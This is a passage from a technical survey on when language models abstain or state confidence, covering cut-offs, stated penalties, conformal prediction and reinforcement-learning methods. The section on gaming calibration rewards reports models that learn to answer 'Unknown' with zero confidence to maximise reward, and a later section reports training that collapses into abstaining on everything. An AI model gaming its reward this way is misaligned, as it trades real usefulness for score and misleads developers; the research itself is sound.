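The developer can use the graded answers to correct this. One way is to replace the stated confidence with the measured accuracy, so that an answer stated at 90% counts as 70% likely to be right. Temperature scaling, described earlier, does something similar with a single adjustable number. Alternatively, the developer can leave the confidence scores alone, try every possible cut-off on the graded answers and keep one that gives the best total. Here, any cut-off between 90 and 96% does so. The developer must repeat this search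 whenever L changes.

Sampling error can also put the cut-off in the wrong place. With 200 answers in a band, a measured accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The third band's true accuracy could therefore be 76%, in which case the system should answer those questions. The cut-off that scores best on this sample also tends to do so partly by chance, so the developer should measure its final score on fresh questions.

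The held-out questions must also resemble the ones users will ask. Moon applied an external cut-off to the P(True) scores of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after recalibrating the scores on graded answers, and compared it with a prompt that stated the cut-off and offered "I abstain" as a reply. When the graded answers came from the same question sets as the test, the external cut-off clearly beat the prompt at 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the external cut-off did worse than the prompt at 75%.

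### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Grading answers only as right or wrong amounts to setting L = 0, which puts the best cut-off at zero. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

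Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine grade answers strictly as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses, and developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests reward guessing.

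Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions might say that a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (Their 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% cut-off, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have announced penalties this way. They want to add such instructions to established tests, such as SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software. When the penalty is unstated, a model that rarely abstains does best under some penalties and one that often abstains does best under others. Stating it lets a single model do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

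### SimpleQA rescored

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* set the goal of answering as many questions correctly as possible while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. In practice, as Kalai and colleagues note, developers often report accuracy alone. By that measure o4-mini narrowly beats the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it gets far more questions wrong (75% against 26%). Applying the penalties to OpenAI's figures gives these scores per 100 questions:

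| L | Cut-off | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

The older model scores higher only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 4% of the reward for a correct answer. But the newer model also guesses too much for most purposes. Its score is positive only when the penalty L is below about 0.85. At higher penalties, a program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher.

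These scores assume that the models would have behaved the same way if the prompt had stated the penalty. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. When the prompt told them always to make their best guess, o4-mini got 20.2% and GPT-5-mini got 21.8%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy with the first prompt was therefore due to abstaining.

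The paper also tests whether stated penalties would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On ordinary SimpleQA, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). GPT-5 fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 stated in the prompt, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question, and the other three models also improved.

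This experiment shows that the proposed scoring would favour a safeguard that accuracy scoring penalises. It didn't test whether developers would respond by building models that hallucinate less. That claim assumes, plausibly, that they optimise for the scores they publish.

### Objections to stating the penalty

Many models largely ignore the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points for a mistake. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that raising the penalty barely changed models' stated confidence. The models kept answering despite the higher penalty, and their scores on hard questions became negative. The four models in the 2026 paper by Kalai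 and colleagues did abstain more as the stated cut-off rose, perhaps because they were newer or because the SimpleQA questions were about obscure facts. They still scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9.

A model can also abstain often without following the stated cut-off. Moon stated a 75% cut-off and found that small open models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Without the added line, some models declined a question at one cut-off but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence is fixed. This happened on up to 40% of one model's questions.

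Part of the difficulty is that a model may lack an accurate estimate of its own probability of being right, and a scoring rule cannot supply one. But even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked only whether to give it, they averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the cut-off.

These results weigh against using a stated penalty to control a deployed system. They weigh less against using one in a test, because models that improve can still score higher on a test that current models fail. Developers can also train models on the same payoffs, as the next section describes.

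Another worry is that models will become too cautious. Kate Soule, a product management director for IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Such a model would have outscored all four leading models at L = 3. If a wrong answer really does users three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, that ranking is right, because users would be better off with no answers than with those models' answers. If the test's designer picked L = 3 arbitrarily, the ranking is weak evidence of usefulness. Testing at several penalties, including zero, shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty.

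Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a cut-off in their questions, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They add that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstaining ignores the size of an error and leaves no place for a hedged guess or a clarifying question.

### Conformal prediction

A cut-off tuned on held-out data comes with no guarantee for new questions. Conformal prediction provides one that holds for any model and any confidence score, however badly calibrated. In its original form it returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, describe the standard version, split conformal prediction:

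1. Choose a target γ, such as 90%, for how often the set should contain the right answer.
2. Collect n calibration examples with known right answers, and compute the model's uncertainty score for each right answer.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × γ, rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose uncertainty score is at or below the cut-off.

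With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If a new question comes from the same source as the examples, the score of its right answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when added to the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, which puts the answer in the set. In general, with n calibration examples and a target of γ, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least γ, and if no two scores are equal it is at most γ + 1/(n + 1).

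The guarantee holds even with a poor confidence score, but the sets become large. In the worst case, every set contains all possible answers, so it always includes the correct one but is useless. Too few calibration examples have the same effect. With nine examples and a target of 95%, the procedure sets the cut-off at the tenth lowest score, which doesn't exist, so it has to accept every answer.

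The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from the same pool of questions are exchangeable. A new group of users, a change of topic or an updated model can break exchangeability, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Moon's cut-off was not conformal, but its failure to carry over from TriviaQA to PopQA shows how easily a change of questions can make a calibrated system unreliable.

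The guarantee also holds only on average. If easy and hard questions are equally common, a system with a 90% guarantee might succeed on 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the hard ones, and it may not be able to identify which are hard. The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration examples. With 99 examples, the long-run success rate for any one cut-off typically differs from 90% by about 3 points.

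### Sampling until confidence is high enough

The standard procedure checks every candidate answer, which is impossible when the answer could be any piece of text. Conf-Gen, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead has the model generate answers one at a time. It stops when an answer's confidence score is above a calibrated level λ, or after a fixed number of attempts, and returns all the different answers generated so far.

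To find λ, the developer generates a full list of answers to each calibration question and marks which are right. The developer can then check, for any λ, where sampling would have stopped and whether the returned answers would have included a right one. Conf-Gen picks the smallest λ for which the share of questions with a right answer returned is at least γ × (n + 1)/n. For a new question from the same source, the returned answers then include a right one with probability at least γ. This guarantee requires that raising λ never makes success less likely, which holds here because raising λ can only add answers.

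Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B, an old and fairly small language model. They calibrated on 2,000 questions, allowed up to 20 answers per question, and used each answer's length-adjusted probability as its confidence score. The success rate on test questions matched the targets. For most targets up to 84%, Conf-Gen returned fewer answers than an earlier conformal method, and so needed less computation. Forcing the model to give a different answer each time made the lists longer, since its first answer was often right.

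At targets of 85% and above, no finite λ was high enough, and the method returned as many answers as it could. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that the system can formally keep its guarantee in such cases by abstaining, if abstention counts as success. But it would then abstain on every question, because λ is the same for all of them. Even with the guarantee, the user has to work out which of the returned answers is right.

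In a variation closer to ordinary abstention, the system generates one answer and returns it only if its confidence is above λ. Abstaining and answering correctly both count as successes. In the worked example, a developer who wants at most 5% of requests to receive a wrong answer needs a success rate of 0.95 × 1,001/1,000, or 95.1%, on the calibration data. Answering the top two bands gives 40 wrong answers in 1,000, a success rate of 96%. Adding the third band would lower the rate to 90%, so the system answers only the top two.

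This guarantee limits the share of all requests that get a wrong answer, whereas selective risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. If the system answers 40% of requests, a limit of 5% of all requests allows up to 12.5% of its answers to be wrong. The conformal cut-off also doesn't depend on how much correct answers are worth. It suits a developer who has a fixed limit on errors, but the L/(1 + L) rule is more suitable if the developer can put a number on the harm an error does.

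The same approach can determine when a chatbot should ask for clarification. In another Conf-Gen experiment, the chatbot keeps asking until a language model scores the question as clear enough to answer. This guarantees that, with probability at least γ, the question is unambiguous when the chatbot answers, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right.

### Pictures that do not copy the training data

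Conformal methods also apply to outputs other than text. Earlier researchers used them to put intervals around the pixels of restored images, which a later section covers. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues applied their method to memorisation, where a model produces a near-copy of an item from its training data. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 does this for some prompts, which may infringe copyright.

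The procedure starts with a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion copy a memorised image. A language model changes one more word or word fragment at each step, beginning with those that contribute most to the copying, and Stable Diffusion generates a picture from every version. Each picture's confidence score depends on how much the prompt alters the network's output during generation, since an unusually strong effect is a sign of memorisation. The system returns the first picture whose score passes the cut-off λ.

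Ten people judged whether each picture was a copy of the original, a new picture with similar content, or something unrelated. The guarantee is that, on average, at least a share γ of the judges would say the delivered picture is not a copy. Unrelated pictures count as successes, so the system could meet any target by delivering only those. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues therefore counted the unrelated pictures separately, and found that many of the delivered pictures were new and had content similar to the original's.

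The evidence is thin because only 52 memorised pictures were available, half for calibration and half for testing. With 26 calibration examples, the formula allows no target above 26/27, or about 96%, and a single test picture can shift the measured average by almost 4 percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that changing more of the prompt makes copying less likely on average, which is reasonable but unproven. If none of the versions passes, the system delivers the last picture anyway, so a developer who wants it to abstain instead has to add a refusal and include it in the calibration.

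## Training language models to abstain or state their confidence

A developer can train a model to abstain, or to state an accurate confidence with each answer. Most recent work does this with reinforcement learning. The main alternative is the simpler method of the previous two sections, which leaves the model unchanged and withholds finished answers whose confidence falls below a cut-off.

### "I don't know" as a training label

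R-Tuning, from 2024, is the best-known example of the older "I don't know" training described in the first section. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a version of R-Tuning for comparison. In that version, the model answers each training question 256 times, and only the questions it never gets right receive the "I don't know" label.

R-Tuning reduces errors but also loses many right answers. Averaged over four sets of factual questions, it cut the share that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered wrongly from 61.4% to 11.3%, and the share it answered correctly from 22.7% to 9.8%. The loss of right answers was far greater on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training questions. A model that had answered 83.0% of them correctly got 2.4% right after R-Tuning and abstained on 91.3%.

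The labels are also crude. A question counts as known if the model answers it correctly even once in 256 attempts, and the labels describe the model before training changed it.

### Rewarding the decision

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, which encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the L/(1 + L) rule, with L = 1, a model that maximises this score answers when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

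The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose four attempts give one right answer (scored 1), one abstention (0) and two wrong answers (−1 each). The average is −0.25, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If the other three attempts are all right, the average is 0.75 and the abstention becomes less likely. Nobody has to label in advance which questions the model can answer. If abstaining also scored −1, training would treat it the same as a wrong answer.

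Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results on CRAG's test questions when it also received documents from a search.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

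Compared with training for accuracy alone, TruthRL lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by about half. Its selective risk was still 26%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained on 84.5% and answered the rest incorrectly. TruthRL also avoided R-Tuning's collapse on GSM8K, answering 84.6% of questions correctly and abstaining on 2.7%.

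Reinforced Hesitation, from Mohamadi and colleagues, makes the penalty for mistakes adjustable. The model receives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a mistake, and the developer trains a separate model for each value of L. Mohamadi and colleagues first tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. With L = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With L = 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones.

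They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns of the table show their scores under two different penalties, in points per 100 problems.

| L in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

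Training with L = 1 almost halved the model's errors and reduced its right answers by only one point. Raising L to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but also reduced right answers by about 25 points, which is worthwhile only if mistakes are harmful enough to justify losing that many right answers.

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient for a developer who serves several kinds of user. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore also trained a single model that is given the penalty in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

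The separate models can also be chained, starting with the most cautious, so that each one passes the questions it abstains on to the next. On MATH, the full chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per question, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers. But it got 10.0% wrong, so it almost never abstained. Without the last model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the L = 1 model alone with one query.

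### Rewarding the stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, leave the decision to the developer and train the model to report how sure it is. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, gives an answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty,

reward = y − (q − y)²,

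where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong answer earns −q².

Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

(q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating p, which earns p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1. An answer with a 20% chance earns at most 0.04 on average.

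For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues took 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the necessary ones, so some questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these questions and also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

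| Training | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated calibration error there. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the model's written analysis of its own uncertainty. When the trained model was told to skip that analysis, its expected calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113.

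RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On the six other sets, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. RLCR trains the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy on the training questions, which does not guarantee a match on other questions. It still did better than training for correctness alone, which made calibration on new subjects worse than before training.

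The results were more mixed after training on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR answered 72.7% of mathematics test questions correctly, about the same as correctness-only training, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, below the separate classifier's 0.78. RLCR matched the classifier when Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. However, accuracy on other subjects then fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone and 47.8% for the untrained model. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

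### How a calibration reward can be gamed

Without the correctness term, the reward would be −(q − y)². An honest model that states q = p would earn −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. A model that knowingly gives a wrong answer with zero confidence would earn exactly 0, so the reward would favor a model that is perfectly calibrated but useless.

The correctness term prevents this only if it is large enough. If the Brier penalty has weight k, an honest answer earns

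p − k × p × (1 − p)

on average. With k = 1 this is p², which is never below zero. With k = 2 it is p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model then does better by giving a surely wrong answer to every question on which it has less than an even chance. A logarithmic penalty with weight 1 has the same defect for every p below about 65%.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit such rewards in practice (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed and measured its accuracy by difficulty.

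| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, consistent with the formula. Some of the models had learned to reply "Unknown" with confidence 0, a problem that measuring calibration alone would not reveal.

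The formula shows when gaming would increase the reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it during training. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty drove accuracy to almost zero even on the easiest third of the questions. On another mathematics set, BigMath, it had almost no effect, although the model got only about a third of the hard questions right. Tan and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

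A reward that cannot be gamed can still produce a less accurate model. One of their designs, which punishes overconfidence especially heavily, satisfies all their conditions, but training with it gave 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions, compared with 53% when rewarding correctness alone and 51% with RLCR's plain Brier penalty.

### CalibraRL's combined reward

TruthRL treats all mistakes alike, however confident the model was. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds half the Brier penalty to TruthRL's rewards for right and wrong answers. It measures confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, so the model does not have to state a number.

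They also adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. Abstaining earns a bonus if the model's other attempts at the question are mostly wrong, and a penalty if they are mostly right. The size of the bonus or penalty depends on the probability, given those attempts, that the model's true accuracy on the question is below 50%. If one of five other attempts is right, that probability is 89% and abstaining adds about 0.39 to the reward. If four of five are right, the probability is 11% and abstaining subtracts about 0.39.

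Zhang and colleagues tested this on three question sets, with retrieved documents, and compared it with TruthRL. For Qwen2.5-7B, right answers rose from about 38% to 40% and wrong ones fell from 23% to 19%. For Llama 3 8B, wrong answers fell from 20% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 42% to 36%. The difference between them stayed at 22 percentage points, so at L = 1 the new reward only made Llama more cautious.

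CalibraRL reduced the calibration error by 31% on average, but it remained large, for example 0.35 for Llama on HotpotQA. When tested on other datasets, a model trained on TriviaQA gave more right than wrong answers on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, but slightly more wrong than right answers on HotpotQA.

### Models that stop answering

Training can also produce a model that abstains on everything, as happened with L = 20 in the logic-puzzle experiments. By the rule from the last section, this model should still answer any puzzle it is more than 95% likely to solve, and the models trained with lower penalties solved many easy puzzles more than 95% of the time. So the reward alone does not explain why the model abstained on every puzzle.

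*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can leave a model stuck abstaining. Suppose a model has come to abstain 99.9% of the time. If it makes eight attempts at a question, all eight will be abstentions in 99% of cases. They all get the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. The model also stops trying solutions, so even if it becomes able to solve the problem, training won't reveal this. The paper proves more generally that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the remaining probability.

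The same thing can happen when a model always answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that if every attempt at a question is an answer, changing the penalty for mistakes shifts every reward by the same amount under its scoring scheme. Comparing each reward with the group average cancels the shift, so the model gets no signal about when abstaining would increase its reward.

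In one of Arora and colleagues' tests, a small network had to solve a maze or retreat to an easily reached safe square. Success earned a reward of 1, retreating earned c and failing earned 0. When trained with standard algorithms and any tested c of 0.3 or more, the network soon retreated every time. With c = 0.1, it stopped retreating. Only a narrow range between these values produced useful behaviour, and a developer cannot know that range beforehand.

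A jump in abstention can be temporary, though. With L = 10, the logic-puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps but on only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on nearly all the hard ones.

Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the objective strongly pushes a model that abstains on everything back towards trying. It also makes the cut-off at c more gradual. Under the ordinary reward, a model whose chance p of being right is below c should never attempt the question, but under the new objective it does best to attempt it a share (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, which is 40% when c = 0.8 and p = 0.5. The extra attempts keep the model exploring but also cause some extra mistakes. If none of the sampled attempts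 at a question succeeds, the first term gives no signal and training still favours abstaining.

They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with five levels of caution in a single model, selected by a sentence in the prompt such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing". On AIME, a difficult American competition, the most cautious setting lowered the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. This is better than Mohamadi and colleagues' result with a single adjustable model. But the success rate was at most 21% before and 18% after, so at least a third of the answers the cautious model still gave were wrong.

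Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the broad test of unanswerable questions described earlier, the trained model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. The developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 0.59. The F1 score combines the share of a model's abstentions that were justified with the share of needed abstentions it made.

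GracefulRL also works where there is no single answer to score. In Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares one at a time and loses on hitting a mine. Stopping safely before the board was clear counted as abstaining. Qwen3-4B, trained only to win, cleared 67.4% of the boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With GracefulRL and c = 0.5, it cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that careful play led to positions that were easier to finish. With a standard algorithm and the same c, the model never won or hit a mine because it always took the safe option.

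### Training compared with filtering

A trained model may make fewer mistakes because it answers fewer questions or because it has learned more right answers, neither of which shows that it has become better at deciding when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects by first setting the filter's cut-off so that both systems answer the same share of questions, then splitting the remaining difference in selective risk into two parts.

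Suppose the original model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 300 of its answers, 250 of them wrong. The remaining 700 answers include 150 errors, a selective risk of 21%. A trained model that abstains on the same 300 questions but makes 35 fewer errors on the other 700 would have a risk of 115/700, or 16%. This improvement would come entirely from better answers, because both systems abstain on the same questions.

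The researchers found something similar for TruthRL. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without giving the models documents to consult. The original model would have got 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained wrong. A filter using semantic entropy did equally well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its risk by about 5 percentage points.

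That suggests training the model for accuracy alone, then adding a filter to decide which questions it answers. The filter here is a probe on the model's hidden state. The table compares the selective risk of each trained method with that of a filter answering the same number of questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. UCPO, a newer method, adjusts the reward for abstaining to avoid collapse.

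| Abstention training | Risk after abstention training | Original model with filter | Accuracy-trained model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |

Adding a filter to the original model beat R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL clearly beat that filtered model, but adding a filter to the accuracy-trained model beat TruthRL by about a point. This lead is fragile because it came from one model, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where the filtered model scored 5 points higher than the average of three TruthRL versions. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

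The filter's clearest advantage is that a developer can move its cut-off at any time. Changing how often a trained model abstains usually requires retraining, and even that may not work. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5, the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. Wei and colleagues had seen a much larger effect from the same change on CRAG, where the abstention rate ranged from 15% to 34%, so the effect evidently depends on the data.

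Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less useful for filtering, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, whose token probabilities and semantic entropy became noticeably worse at separating right from wrong answers. A probe refitted after training held up much better, so it would be a mistake to reuse a filter from before training.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) tried both approaches on a larger model, Qwen3-14B. First, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on 504 trivia questions, with cut-offs of 60, 75 and 90% stated in the prompt. They compared four versions that differed in how they grouped the attempts, scheduled the cut-offs and set the penalty for a mistake. For the second approach, they left the model unchanged and trained a selector, a lightly modified copy that judges whether a given answer is right. They trained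 the selector on 2,000 questions with four answers each and calibrated it on another 500 questions.

They ran every version three times with different random seeds and tested at cut-offs of 65% and 85%, which they had not used in training. Scores in the table are points per 100 questions under the paper's scheme, in which always abstaining scores 0. The simple filter uses the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

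| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off stated in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best of four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

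On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the simple filter, with fewer errors. It beat the filter with all three seeds. Most of the extra answers came at the 85% cut-off, where the selector released about a fifth of the 2,000 answers and the simple filter released only 2.

Reinforcement learning was a large improvement on the prompt but gave no reliable gain beyond that. For example, making the reward depend on the stated cut-off helped with two seeds and hurt with the third. Raising the cut-off from 65% to 85% reduced the best version's coverage by only 2 points. The comparison favours the selector somewhat, because it learned from four times as many questions. But the selector's three training runs took under 2 hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

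On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, every method scored below a program that always abstains. The researchers had fitted the methods on TriviaQA alone. Strict grading explains part of the result, because it counted some right answers as wrong when the wording differed. After a reviewer corrected a sample of the grades, the selector's score rose to −0.4, which is too close to zero to tell whether the true score is positive or negative. The selector still beat the simple filter on TriviaQA after the corrections.

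Two results appear to favour training a model to abstain over filtering its answers by stated confidence. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer errors than RLCR with a cut-off on its stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar advantage for Reinforced Hesitation whenever mistakes carried a penalty. Both tests were on mathematics, though. In Damani and colleagues' own mathematics experiments, RLCR's stated confidence ranked answers much worse than a separate classifier did, so a better filter might close the gap.

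### When to train and when to filter

For short factual questions, a filter is the better first step. It costs less than training the model, it can serve users with different tolerances for error, and developers can change its cut-off without new training. If the developer can also afford to train the model, it is safer to train for accuracy and then fit a new probe or selector to the trained model's answers.

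Training the model to decide whether to abstain makes more sense when it acts in several steps, as in Minesweeper, because it may do something it cannot undo before a filter can check the final result. This training can also suit a product that has one fixed penalty for errors and cannot add a scoring step after each answer. The developer should then watch the abstention rate on easy questions during training, since a lasting rise is an early sign of collapse, and check how often all attempts at a question end the same way.

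RLCR is the natural choice when a person or another program will use the model's stated confidence, for instance to decide which answers to check. The weight on the Brier penalty should not exceed the reward for a right answer, and developers should monitor accuracy on hard questions as closely as calibration.

Any method needs a test on questions from a different source than the training data, with a program that always abstains as the baseline. On NQ-Open, that baseline scored higher than every method in the Qwen3-14B study, including those that had worked on TriviaQA.

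## Scoring generated images and discarding the doubtful ones

A developer can tune a language model's filter on a few hundred questions with known answers, but a request for a picture of a black swan has no single right answer. Researchers studying image generators therefore usually score a large batch of pictures, discard those with the worst scores, and check whether the rest look more like real photographs.

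One way to score an image is to vary the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and measure how much the image changes. Another is to have a second model describe the image and compare the description with the prompt. A newer approach is to train the generator to predict its own error as it generates the image.

### FID, precision and recall

The usual measure of a set of pictures is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. To compute it, one runs generated and real pictures through Inception, an image classifier, and records a list of internal features for each picture. The FID compares the averages and the spread of these features in the two sets. With a single feature, the formula is

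FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)².

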